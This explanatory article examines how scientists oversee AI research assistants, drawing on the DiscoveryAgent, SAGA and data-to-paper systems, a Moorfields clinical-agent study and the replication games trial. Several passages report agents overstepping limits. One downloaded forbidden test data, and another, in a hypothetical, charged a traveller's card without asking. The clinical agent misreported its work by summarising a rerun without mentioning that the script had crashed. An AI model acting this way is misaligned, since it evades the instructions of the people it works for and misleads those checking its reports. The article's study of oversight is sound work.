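# Human oversight of AI research assistants: how much guidance is needed, and whether repeated refinement keeps results true to the scientist's aims

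## How a scientist guides an AI research assistant, and what the guidance costs

An AI research assistant is a system based on a large language model that searches literature, analyses data, runs experiments or drafts papers for a scientist. The scientist writes a request in ordinary language. The assistant splits it into steps, writes and runs any code they need, and returns a report. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed recent systems and found that in most of them, people set the goal at the start and judge the output at the end. Other systems let the scientist step in along the way. Stepping in takes time, and it is unclear how much of it is worthwhile, or whether several rounds of correction bring a result closer to the scientist's aims, to the truth, or to both.

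*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which an economist who specialises in insurance markets repeatedly corrected an AI system. The economist gave the system an open-ended instruction to find economically interesting patterns in the American Community Survey, a large household survey that the US Census Bureau runs every year. An early analysis compared the share of income that homeowners spend on insurance in six states, three exposed to hurricanes and three less so. The economist wanted a description of who pays how much, but the system kept trying to identify causes, which figures like these cannot establish. Florida premiums rose sharply after several large hurricanes, but in the same years insurers were also losing money in court, paying more for reinsurance and going bankrupt. So the economist corrected the system between runs and narrowed the work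 from six states to Florida in 2018 and 2023. The project took seven runs.

A refinement round is one cycle in which the assistant produces something, the scientist responds and the assistant revises. DiscoveryAgent stops after every round and proposes hypotheses for the next one. The scientist can accept a proposal, edit it, send it back with comments or replace it, and can add standing guidance such as a ban on causal language. A checkpoint is a fixed point at which a system stops until a human approves, edits or rejects its work. (In software engineering, the word also means a saved copy of a program's state.) An intervention is any single human input after the work has begun, from a bare approval to a detailed correction.

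DiscoveryAgent can also run in autonomous mode, where it receives only the task and chooses its own hypotheses until its budget runs out. In co-pilot mode, a human gives input at chosen stages and the assistant does the rest.

### What the scientist wants and what is true

Intent is what the scientist wants from the work, including the scope, methods and standards that the first request doesn't mention. First requests usually leave out a great deal. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for a to-do app without mentioning the programming language, platform or features. Research requests are even less specific. *IntentRL* (2026) uses the example "give me a report about deep research agents", which could call for technical details of memory and design or for a survey of uses in finance and health care, though the person asking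 wants only some of this.

The scientist can't always fix the problem by writing a longer request, either. As Long and Chilton (2026) point out in *SPEAR*, people may not know exactly what they want until they see what the system produces. The economist's rule against causal claims may have seemed too obvious to state until the system broke it. Intent also covers how the work gets done. Long and Chilton imagine a travel agent program that books the right flight but, finding the company account expired, charges the traveller's own card without asking.

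Faithfulness to intent is how well the output answers the question the scientist meant to ask, in the way they intended. Correctness is whether the output's claims are true and supported by the data, whatever the scientist wanted. A table of Californian insurance premiums could be correct but useless for the economist's purposes. Queen and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in a genetics project. One round required grouping genes into families of paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. The system grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" ended up in one family. The analysis looked like the one required, but its conclusion was unsound, and the error was found only in a later audit.

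Only the scientist can judge whether a result is faithful to their aims. Verification, meaning a check that the result is correct, can be done by the scientist, another person or a program. A scientist who reads a draft and likes it has therefore confirmed, at most, that it is faithful.

A research question rarely dictates a single analysis. For example, the typical Florida premium can be calculated with or without homeowners who report paying nothing. Queen and colleagues left them out of the premium figures and studied them separately, but including them would also be defensible. Each choice belongs to a different specification, which is a complete set of choices about variables, sample, controls and statistical model. Because many specifications are defensible, a scientist can keep refining the request until the analysis gives the answer they hoped for. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*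 (2026) examines this danger using AI agents assigned opposing beliefs.

### How much the system decides alone

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, a system that illustrates several arrangements between full autonomy and constant supervision. SAGA designs candidate antibiotics, magnetic materials and chemical plant layouts by searching for designs that score well on numerical objectives. It also revises the list of objectives as it goes, because no list captures everything a chemist cares about.

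Four modules run in a loop. A planner proposes objectives, such as low toxicity to human cells. An implementer writes the program that scores a design on each objective. An optimizer generates designs and keeps the high scorers. An analyzer studies those designs and reports what is wrong with them, and the planner starts again from that report.

SAGA's three modes differ in which modules a human can reach.

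- **Co-pilot.** Scientists work with both the planner and the analyzer. They accept or rewrite the proposed objectives and the analysis, and the other two modules run alone.
- **Semi-pilot.** Scientists respond only to the analyzer's report. The planner decides what to do about their comments.
- **Autopilot.** All four modules run without human input.

An example shows how the first two modes differ. While SAGA was designing nanobodies (small antibody fragments) in semi-pilot mode, scientists noticed that one loop of the designed proteins scored badly on a measure of how confidently software could predict its shape. They suggested making the designs more stable, and SAGA proposed either giving that score more weight or letting the loop fold into a helix. In co-pilot mode, the scientists could have rewritten the objective themselves. By the general definition above, semi-pilot is still a co-pilot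 mode, but scientists can intervene at fewer points.

At these points, people often add knowledge that isn't yet captured in any objective. In the antibiotic work, chemists could spot uncommon rings and other structures that make a molecule hard to synthesise, and add constraints against them early. Du and colleagues recommend autopilot when the constraints are already well specified and the scientists have come to trust the system.

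*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a general scale of how much people intervene. Its six levels run from 0, where AI performs only the calculations and searches that someone explicitly requests, to 5, where a system finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. The scale deliberately leaves out how intelligent the system is and how good its science is. SAGA falls short of level 5 even on autopilot, because a person still writes the goal.

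### Five ways of steering

A scale of autonomy shows how much people intervene but little about what they do. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides human input into clarification, which acts on the system's input, feedback, which acts on its output, and control, which acts on its actions. A more specific division helps when a scientist is guiding a research assistant, because each way of steering guards against a different error.

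Narrowing the query guards against answers to the wrong question. "Patterns in the survey" allows thousands of analyses, far more than "what Florida homeowners paid for insurance in 2018 and 2023." The scientist can narrow the query by writing one sentence. This does not prevent mistakes within the narrower question, and if the question is narrowed at the outset, the assistant will not find anything that lies outside it.

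Restricting the data or the sources guards against conclusions that rest on unsuitable evidence, such as data from the wrong years, an unreliable website, or data that the scientist was saving for a final test. An instruction may not be enough to enforce the restriction. In one autonomous run, DiscoveryAgent was developing a model to predict the effects of protein mutations and downloaded the test data despite an instruction to stay away from it. Queen and colleagues went back to an earlier point in the run, blocked the web addresses and isolated the system's files before continuing.

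An assistant can prevent some misreadings by asking a clarifying question before or during the work. *IntentRL* observes that this matters less in ordinary chat, where the user can correct a misunderstanding at once. An assistant that works for hours before it reports can build a great deal on a wrong guess. Clarifying questions help only if the assistant notices the ambiguity, and it won't ask if it has already settled on a wrong reading.

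Approving each stage keeps an early mistake from spreading. A scientist who checks the sample before the assistant fits any models can catch a wrong population, or code that dropped half the records, before it affects later results. How much this helps depends on how carefully the scientist checks, and someone who approves twenty requests a day may stop reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades systems by the user's role, lists meaningless approvals as an open problem at the level where the user is mainly an approver.

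Correcting results comes last and can in principle repair any error of intent or fact, provided the scientist notices it. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) separates evaluative feedback, such as a rating, from corrective feedback, such as a direct edit. With only a low rating, the assistant has to guess what was wrong. A direct edit fixes the passage but may not fix the cause of the error. For example, if the economist deletes a sentence claiming that hurricanes raised premiums, the causal analysis behind it remains, and the next draft may repeat the claim.

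### What the guidance costs

All of this guidance takes the scientist's time, but so does skipping it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to prepare a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. The first checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. In Lijo's view, whoever runs into the wrong figures will have to make up the time the second analyst saved.

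A simple model can keep track of both sides. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and real projects will be messier. The time the scientist spends is

*human time = time to specify the task + (number of rounds × time per round) + verification time.*

Suppose an analysis takes one hour to specify, four rounds of half an hour each, and three hours of verification at the end. That makes six hours. Now suppose the scientist considers adding a checkpoint after the assistant has selected its sample. The checkpoint pays when

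*chance of an error there × chance the human catches it × hours the error would cost > hours the checkpoint takes.*

Catching an error at a checkpoint saves the extra hours the scientist would lose by finding it late instead of fixing it on the spot. Suppose the assistant picks a wrong sample one time in five, and missing it adds ten hours of work because everything built on it has to be redone. Checking the sample takes half an hour, and the scientist catches four out of five wrong samples. The checkpoint then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 hours for half an hour's work.

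The same checkpoint wastes time if the scientist catches few errors. At a catch rate of 10%, it takes thirty minutes but saves only 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 hours, or twelve minutes. The catch rate must exceed 25% for the checkpoint to save more time than it takes.

| Arrangement | Hours the scientist spends | Expected hours lost to an uncaught error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
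| Checkpoint, catches 80% | 6.5 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Checkpoint, catches 25% | 6.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Checkpoint, catches 10% | 6.5 | 1.8 | 8.3 |

The last column is the one to compare with the time the job would take by hand. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) argue that AI assistance saves labour only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time for manual work, however quickly the AI produces its draft. A scientist who could do this analysis alone in seven and a half hours would save time by using the assistant with a good checkpoint, but would lose time without one.

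Much therefore depends on the chance of catching an error, which is probably the hardest of these numbers to know. Lijo models checking as a search. If a mistake is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An expert who needs twenty minutes on average will catch 78% of wrong samples in half an hour, about what the example assumed. Someone from another field who needs two hours on average will catch 22%, just under break-even. The type of error also matters, because the same half hour may be useful for checking faithfulness but almost no help in checking correctness. The economist could recognise an unwanted causal claim by reading the report, whereas the false gene families were in the code.

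Lijo's model also gives an error rate below which even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. That rate is κ divided by the extra time lost to a missed error. For the expert in the example, it is 20 minutes over 600, or about 3.3%. To be 95% confident that an assistant is that reliable, the scientist would have to check 89 samples of this kind and find no errors.

The scientist's time is also more valuable when more work is waiting. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute of review delays that work, so it makes sense for a reviewer with a long queue to let riskier drafts through unread. An assistant that produces drafts faster than anyone can read them creates that queue by itself.

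The break-even rule accounts for interventions that catch an error or do nothing, but not for those that make the work worse. A scientist can overrule a sound choice or send the assistant after a bad idea, and Wu and colleagues report that giving people more say can bring diminishing and sometimes negative returns. A fuller version would subtract the chance of such harm multiplied by the hours it would waste.

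## Data-to-paper and clinical data agents: where automated analysis needed correction

Data-to-paper is an early system that takes a dataset and returns a complete research paper. Roy Kishony's group at the Technion in Israel built it and ran it both with and without human comments. Ifargan, Hafner, Kishony and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, and published the final version in *NEJM AI* that December. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models whose training data ended in September 2021, so its error rates are out of date, but the same kind of mistake persists. In 2026, a much newer model working on clinical records still chose the wrong patients and fitted the wrong formulas, and its reports still looked sound.

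### From a dataset to a paper in 17 steps

The user supplies the data files and a written description of what they contain. Data-to-paper then follows a fixed sequence. It explores the data, searches the literature, and chooses a research goal and a hypothesis. It plans the statistical tests, writes and runs the analysis code, and builds the tables. After a second literature search, it writes the paper section by section. A full run takes about an hour.

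Each step is a separate conversation with the language model. The model receives only the earlier results that the developers considered relevant to that step, which makes it less likely to mix in unrelated material or invent things. An ordinary program then checks the format of the model's output. In one run, it rejected a literature query as too long and prompted the model for a shorter one.

At some steps, a second conversation with the model acts as a reviewer. One draft analysis of exercise and diabetes accounted for age and body mass index but little else. The reviewer agent objected that the analysis left out confounders (factors that could affect both exercise and diabetes), and the revised code added sex, education and income. In co-pilot mode, a human can comment after the reviewer agent finishes, and the step repeats until the human approves the result.

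Code goes through more checks than text does. The program confirms that the code has the required sections, catches crashes and warnings while it runs, and makes sure that the output files exist and contain what they should. The developers also restricted the statistics packages to block mistakes that ChatGPT often made. These checks catch broken code and some statistical mistakes, but they can't test whether the analysis suits the question.

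The developers also added links between the results and the code. Before the model writes the results section, the program labels every number in the tables, and the model has to attach the matching label to each number it writes. If it needs a number that isn't in the tables, such as an odds ratio derived from a regression coefficient, it writes the formula and an explanation. The program rejects any number without a valid link. A reader of the finished paper can click on a number and follow it to the table, then to the output file, and then to the lines of code that produced it. Ifargan and colleagues call such papers "data-chained".

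Users can give the system a research question (a fixed goal) or let it choose its own (an open goal). They can also run it in co-pilot mode or in autonomous mode, which the developers call autopilot. Even in autopilot, a person still approved each step, though without commenting. The developers also restarted one run three times because its research question was too close to earlier ones.

### Where a few comments made the difference

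Ifargan and colleagues tried the system on five public datasets and read through the resulting papers and code by hand.

| Dataset | Goal | Mode | Runs | Papers with major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey, 253,680 responses | Open | Autopilot | 5 | 1 |
| Twitter interactions in the US Congress | Open | Autopilot | 5 | 1 |
| Covid infections among health workers | Open | Autopilot | 4 | 4 |
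| Covid infections among health workers | Open | Co-pilot | 1 | 0 |
| Change in treatment policy for newborns | Fixed | Autopilot | 10 | 2, of which 1 reached a wrong overall conclusion |
| Breathing-tube depth in children, original goal | Fixed | Autopilot | 10 | 9 |
| Breathing-tube depth in children, two narrower goals | Fixed | Autopilot | 10 each | 1 to 2 per goal |
| Breathing-tube depth in children, original goal | Fixed | Co-pilot | 3 | 0 |

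The headline figure, that autonomous runs produced papers without major errors in about 80 to 90% of cases, comes from the easier rows and is based on small samples. For instance, eight good papers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

In one of the two failures on the easy datasets, on the health survey, the statistics were sound, but the model had invented part of its goal at the outset and drew conclusions about diabetes that the data couldn't support. In the other, on the Congress data, the analysis was wrong, and so were the paper's claims about party affiliation and Twitter interactions.

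The infection dataset was harder because it came in two files and followed each health worker over uneven time intervals. On autopilot, the system merged the files incorrectly or lumped the intervals together, which distorted the data before any statistical tests. In the co-piloted run, a human made about 15 short comments on the analysis and its interpretation, and the system produced a sound paper that matched parts of earlier published work.

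The breathing-tube task came from a published study that compared several ways of predicting how deep a tube should go. The co-piloted runs needed even less help on this task. According to the preprint, each run took two or three single-sentence comments, usually while the system was writing code. The comments almost certainly helped. Three good papers is a small sample, but if each run had only a 10% chance of success, three in a row would happen by luck one time in a thousand.

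Other people's comments might not work as well, because the original commenters had built the system and could compare its work with a published analysis. Ifargan and colleagues stress that co-piloting depends strongly on the human's expertise. The infection result also comes from a single co-piloted run.

A count of comments also leaves out much of the human work. Ifargan and colleagues developed their goals and data descriptions by trial and error, running pilots and rewording whatever the model had misread. Vaguer descriptions could lead to more errors. In the previous section's cost model, this preparation is part of the time needed to specify the task, but the published figures don't include it.

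The error rate also fell, from 90% to between 10 and 20%, when the developers narrowed the goal by asking the system to compare fewer prediction models on the same data. But a scientist who wanted the full comparison would then have a correct answer to a smaller question, whereas co-piloting kept the original question.

### Five stages of a clinical analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) looks more closely at where such an analysis goes wrong. The researchers gave a language-model agent the records of 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. The eyes had been treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. An earlier team had already analysed these records and released the data and code, as Fu and colleagues describe in *Insights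 from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (2020), so the researchers could check the agent's work against the earlier analysis.

The earlier analysis measured how long treated eyes took to reach a score of 70 letters on an eye chart, how long they stayed at that level, and how long they took to decline to 35 letters. It used Kaplan–Meier estimates to find the time by which half the eyes had reached each outcome, and Cox models to estimate how much faster or slower eyes reached it depending on factors such as age. A Cox model expresses each effect as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.43 for every five letters of starting vision means that eyes that start with five more letters reach the outcome at a 43% higher rate.

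Wu, Fu and colleagues tested one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three modes. In Chat it couldn't run scripts on its own. In Code it wrote files and ran programs on the user's computer, and in Cowork it could also choose the programming language and the approach. Each mode received three levels of guidance:

- the data alone, with a request for research questions;
- the three outcomes, with a request to write an analysis plan and carry it out;
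- a detailed plan, written by the investigators, to carry out.

The investigators ran each combination three times, for 27 runs in total. They then judged five stages separately: asking questions, planning, selecting patients, running the statistics and writing up.

The agent did well at the stages that consist mostly of language. Graders gave its 18 research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, but only 3.0 for novelty. Three of the questions were hard to answer because the data lacked the necessary variables. All nine plans chose appropriate methods, and the agent almost always copied numbers correctly from its logs into a summary. Its longer write-ups were more mixed. Eight of 17 satisfied the reviewers on every count, and two contained clinically important errors. In one of those two, the agent claimed that a drug worked better on an outcome for which the original study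 had found no difference.

Most of the problems were in the code, and a good plan didn't guarantee good code even when the agent had written both. One of the two best plans specified how to handle starting vision, but the script handled it differently and crashed. The agent then fixed the script and summarised the new run without mentioning the crash. The other plan excluded the number of injections from the Cox model, but the code included it. The vaguest of the nine plans led to one of the most accurate sets of patients. There were too few runs to conclude that planning is useless, but a scientist who approves a plan can't assume that the code follows it.

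The Kaplan–Meier estimates hardly varied between runs, which made them look like the most dependable part, but this consistency doesn't show that they were correct. The median time at 70 letters or better was 0.54 years in every completed run, compared with 1.1 years in the abstract of the original study. The two analyses may have defined the outcome differently. Wu, Fu and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy in the body of their paper.

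### What the detailed plan fixed

When the agent was given only the outcomes, seven of nine runs selected 5,794 eyes for the first analysis instead of the reference 5,978. With the detailed plan, seven of the eight runs that finished selected the reference number. (Wu, Fu and colleagues write that all eight did, but their table lists 5,809 eyes for one run.) The plan's explicit criteria for who belongs in the study evidently helped the agent match the reference number.

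The detailed plan excluded the injection count from the Cox model and explained why, yet all eight completed runs included it. Injections accumulate over years of treatment, so a model that treats the total as known from the start uses information from the future. The agent did divide each eye's follow-up into time intervals as the plan described, so it was better at carrying out the steps in the plan than at omitting what the plan excluded.

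In four of those eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision was between 1.22 and 1.26, well below the reference of 1.434, while the other four were within 1% of it. The less guided runs did better on this measure. Five of them reported a ratio of 1.075 per letter, an unusual unit, which is equivalent to about 1.44 per five letters (1.075⁵). After that conversion, seven of the eight less guided runs that reported a ratio were within 1% of the reference. The runs are too few to show that the detailed plan did harm, but they do show that guidance can remove one error while another persists or even spreads.

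Including the injection count clearly departed from the plan. Whether it was also incorrect depends on how the model used it. The original study's abstract reports a hazard ratio for the number of injections, so Fu and colleagues must have estimated its effect. A checker therefore has to look at both whether a variable is in the formula and how it is used there.

### Why the wrong cohort looked right

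The 184 missing eyes show how an error in selecting the cohort, the set of patients in a study, can go unnoticed. Wu, Fu and colleagues traced the error to code that used "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to." They don't specify which variable was affected. In a hypothetical study of patients aged 50 or older, the same error would exclude everyone who is exactly 50.

A filter that removes too many patients is still a valid filter, so nothing crashes and the agent fits its models to the patients who remain. It reports a cohort of 5,794, which is only 3% too small and looks reasonable. Wu, Fu and colleagues knew that the right number was 5,978 because someone had done the analysis before, but a new study would have no earlier result to check against.

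The later results also show little sign of a problem. In the less guided runs, the estimated median time to reach 70 letters was about two years, in line with the original study. In five of them, the model's concordance was 0.749, matching the reference value. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will reach the outcome first, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

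Repeating the whole analysis wouldn't have revealed the mistake. All six runs in Chat and Code mode made it and arrived at the same 5,794 eyes, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Comparing the report with the logs wouldn't have revealed it either, because the agent copied the number correctly.

The missing eyes did little damage to the main results in this dataset, but another silent error did more. In one Cowork run, the agent switched from R to Python and split the follow-up periods into too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty model looked better than the correct one. The same run reversed the effect of starting vision on how long eyes stay above 70 letters. The agent called this result paradoxical and carried on. An eye specialist could have caught the reversal from the text alone, since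 better starting vision should help, but the text gave no such clue about the missing eyes.

Even the reference analysis had weaknesses. Several variables violated the Cox model's assumption that a factor's effect stays proportionally the same over time, and the original code did not account for the grouping of data by patient. The agent reproduced these weaknesses, and none of its original runs tested the assumption. A single request from the investigators later led the agent to carry out such tests in 17 of 18 runs, but this depended on someone knowing what to ask for.

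### Does tracing the numbers make checking cheap?

Ifargan and colleagues present linked numbers as a new standard of verifiability. The links surely save time for a reader who would otherwise have to search the code. It is unknown how much time they save, because the researchers report no comparison of checking with and without links, and most of the papers they vetted predate the feature.

*FactReview* (2026) presents a peer-review system that links each claim in a paper to evidence for or against it. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used it found an average of 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 when they worked alone, and they spent 74.1% less time. But FactReview also searches the literature and runs the paper's code, so the improvement can't be attributed to the links alone. The higher count also doesn't show that reviewers found most of the problems.

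Links are most useful when a number is real but in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agents' files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that merely looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of these misplaced values. A link to the exact source gives the reader a quick way to spot them. (AutoResearchClaw, the subject of a later section, uses a registry of verified numbers that has limits of its own.)

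Automatic tracing still leaves much of the work to people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also examines the words around each number. It certified 85 claims, about 23% of those it examined, and human annotators agreed with 78 of them. Many of the claims it couldn't certify turned out to be traceable, so a scientist can't simply discard the uncertified claims.

In the two systems above, however, errors rarely came from copying. Data-to-paper's ten open-goal papers on the simple datasets all had tables that correctly represented the analysis, including the two papers with major errors. The eye-clinic agent usually copied its own results faithfully. A link from "5,794 eyes" would lead to the line of code that selected them, and that line did produce 5,794, but the reader would still have to notice that it should have included the patients on the boundary. A link therefore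 saves time in finding the relevant code, but much less time in judging it.

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of this difference in *Fail Loudly*. They examined 580 runs in which an existing data-analysis agent had scored zero, and found that 405 had produced a wrong answer that looked normal. In one case, the agent was supposed to put two top-five lists side by side but paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. Yan and colleagues then built a system that records each operation and checks it against what the data contain. Among the answers the agents delivered, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the right data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

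Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give an example of a query that runs without errors but selects the wrong patients, because it uses the date of a clinic visit instead of the date of diagnosis. A program can detect a merge with no matching key, but it can detect the wrong date only if someone has written down which date the study needs. Dutta and Moharir propose that an agent record its intended population, filters and calculations in a short contract, so that a person or a program can compare the code with it.

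Dutta and Moharir also tested whether correct answers came from valid calculations, using 100 database questions and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Depending on the prompt, the model got 20 to 24 answers right, but 46% to 59% of those came from calculations that failed the check. The rate was lowest when the model wrote a contract first, with 11 bad calculations among 24 correct answers. Writing the query directly produced the same number of bad calculations, but among only 20 correct answers. The test is too small to show whether contracts help. The check also relied on one reference query per question, so it may have rejected some unusual but valid approaches.

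Keeping criteria in an explicit list can make corrections faster. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that stores the definition of a patient cohort as a structured list and changes only the parts that a clinician's correction affects. Compared with rewriting the whole definition, this cut the average waiting time after a completed run by 64.8%. Accuracy hardly changed, with the corrected definitions scoring 77.0% against the reference criteria and the rewritten ones 76.4%, on a measure that penalises both missing and unwanted criteria. A clinician can do more rounds of refinement in the same time, but still needs to check each one.

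Wu, Fu and colleagues call the time spent on that checking a "verification time-tax" and believe it cancels out much of the time the agent saves. They don't report how many hours it took. They recommend that experts compare the model formula with the plan line by line and check the rules for who enters the cohort. Some of this is quick for someone who knows the data. Checking the row count could have exposed the run with 83,088 rows, and if the plan states whether the boundary value counts, the checker knows what to look for.

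## The replication games: a randomised trial of three levels of AI autonomy

Wu, Fu and colleagues leave it to experts to find hidden mistakes by reading the code line by line. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how well researchers do this kind of checking and whether an AI assistant helps. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science study to check. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to leave the work to ChatGPT. The data-to-paper experiments had compared an AI system with and without human comments but had no group of people working alone.

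The trial ran as seven one-day events, the "AI replication games", between February and November 2024. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. A first analysis came out in January 2025 as a working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. Brodeur and colleagues published the final version, with revised error counts, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026.

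### Three tasks, and a rule against reading

The participants ranged from master's students to professors. They received co-authorship regardless of how well their team did. The organisers grouped them by statistics program (Stata or R) and by whether they attended in person, then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT without limit.

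The other 35 teams were AI-led, and their members were not allowed to read the article or look at the data or code. They uploaded the files to ChatGPT, along with a picture of the table or figure to reproduce, and could ask it for a summary. ChatGPT first had to try the analysis in its own Python environment. If that failed, members could run ChatGPT's code on their own computers, changing only file paths and settings. The organisers relied on members' honesty to enforce this.

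AI-led teams could prompt ChatGPT all day, so this wasn't quite autonomous mode, but they had to guide it without seeing the material. If ChatGPT misdescribed the code, they had no permitted way of finding out.

Each team had seven hours for three tasks. The first was to run the article's original code on the original data and reproduce a few selected numbers. Reproducing a number doesn't show that it is correct, because code that miscodes a variable produces the same wrong number every time. The second task was to find coding errors, which the organisers classed as major if they could in principle affect the article's claims. The third was to propose and run two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a result survives a reasonable change of method.

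The organisers chose 12 studies with errors that they knew about but nobody had made public, so ChatGPT couldn't have learned about them in training. One study related arrests and convictions to terrorism in European countries. It recorded zero attacks for some countries in years before they joined the European Union, when the terrorism dataset didn't cover them. In a study of housing discrimination, the variable for people of colour was zero both for white people and for people listed as "other". Like the missing eyes in the Moorfields analysis, these mistakes don't stop the code from running.

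### Reproduction rates and robustness checks

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
| Average minutes to reproduce, successful teams only | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
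| Teams that ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

ChatGPT made no clear difference to the reproduction rate when people could use it freely. It could add little, since the organisers had already reproduced the results with only minor changes and nearly all the human-only teams did too. It didn't clearly save time either. Brodeur and colleagues' working paper gives median times of 72 minutes for AI-assisted teams and 78 for human-only teams, but a few assisted teams took almost the whole day, which raised the AI-assisted average above the human-only average. In focus groups the following spring, AI-assisted participants nevertheless reported that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

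The AI-led rate of 37% is harder to interpret because it reflects the interface and the restrictions on users as well as the model. The original code was in Stata or R, but ChatGPT's own environment ran only Python, and its upload limits ruled out some large data files. Brodeur and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do. They also suggest that even this rate could be useful for a cheap first pass, since reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at leading economics journals.

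Such a pass could confirm that some papers' code works. A failure would reveal little, because 22 of the 35 AI-led teams failed even though every paper in the trial was reproducible. A success would not show that the paper was sound, since all 12 papers contained errors.

A good robustness check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's method was valid. Every human-only and AI-assisted team proposed at least one. Six AI-led teams proposed no good ones, mostly because their checks were vague or were repeats of analyses the original authors had already run. Someone who had read the article could have recognised the repeats.

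### Fewer major errors with ChatGPT than without it

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the event, software, attendance, team size and seniority, the gap was 1.02 major errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). The unadjusted gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), because the counts varied widely between teams.

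The gap in major errors also remained after a recount. In the working paper, human-only teams found an average of 1.36 major errors and AI-assisted teams found 0.63. Human-only teams found more minor errors than AI-assisted teams in the working paper (1.42 versus 0.94) but fewer in the final version, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers also calculated the share of known errors each team missed, which averaged 85%. AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, but the confidence interval runs from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. There is good evidence that the assisted teams reported fewer major errors, but it's less clear that they were more likely to overlook any given one.

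The teams caught 15% of the known errors, which is worrying in itself. In the earlier checkpoint example, the scientist had to catch a quarter of the wrong samples for the check to be worthwhile. Leaving out the AI-led teams would raise the catch rate only to around 20%. However, the teams were reading strangers' code, and a scientist who knows the data should do better.

### Over-reliance and other explanations

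One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a monitoring task with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse than people without it, missing events it failed to flag and following its advice when it was wrong. In the replication games, AI-assisted teams reported no more false errors than human-only teams, so if automation bias played a role, it probably led people to skip code that ChatGPT hadn't flagged rather than to accept false errors it reported.

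If over-reliance was the cause, one might expect heavier users of ChatGPT to have found fewer errors. They did in the working paper, where AI-assisted teams that sent more than 19 prompts found 0.53 major errors on average, compared with 0.72 for the rest. But in the final version, the teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret, because the teams decided how much to prompt, and a team that was stuck may have prompted more.

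ChatGPT may also have taken up time that people would otherwise have spent reading code. Focus-group participants, mainly those from AI-led teams, complained of prompt fatigue, overconfident answers and long debugging loops. The teams logged when they reproduced the result and when they found each error, but not how long they spent reading. AI-assisted teams took an average of 130 minutes to find their first major error and human-only teams took 111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

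Lack of practice is unlikely to fully explain why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than the human-only teams. The AI-assisted teams had only an hour of training, and in the working paper the 12 teams with an advanced ChatGPT user found an average of 0.83 major errors, compared with 0.52 for the other 23. But even those 12 were well below the human-only average of 1.36 in the same count.

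The choice of software complicates all of these explanations. In the working paper, Brodeur and colleagues reported that AI-assisted teams using Stata found about one fewer major error than human-only teams, while there was essentially no gap among R users. In the final version, human-only Stata teams again found more major errors than any other group. If ChatGPT had simply made people careless, R users should have missed more errors too. ChatGPT may have been less useful for Stata code, or the Stata papers may have contained errors that careful reading was more likely to reveal. The trial can't separate these two possibilities because the Stata and R teams worked on different papers.

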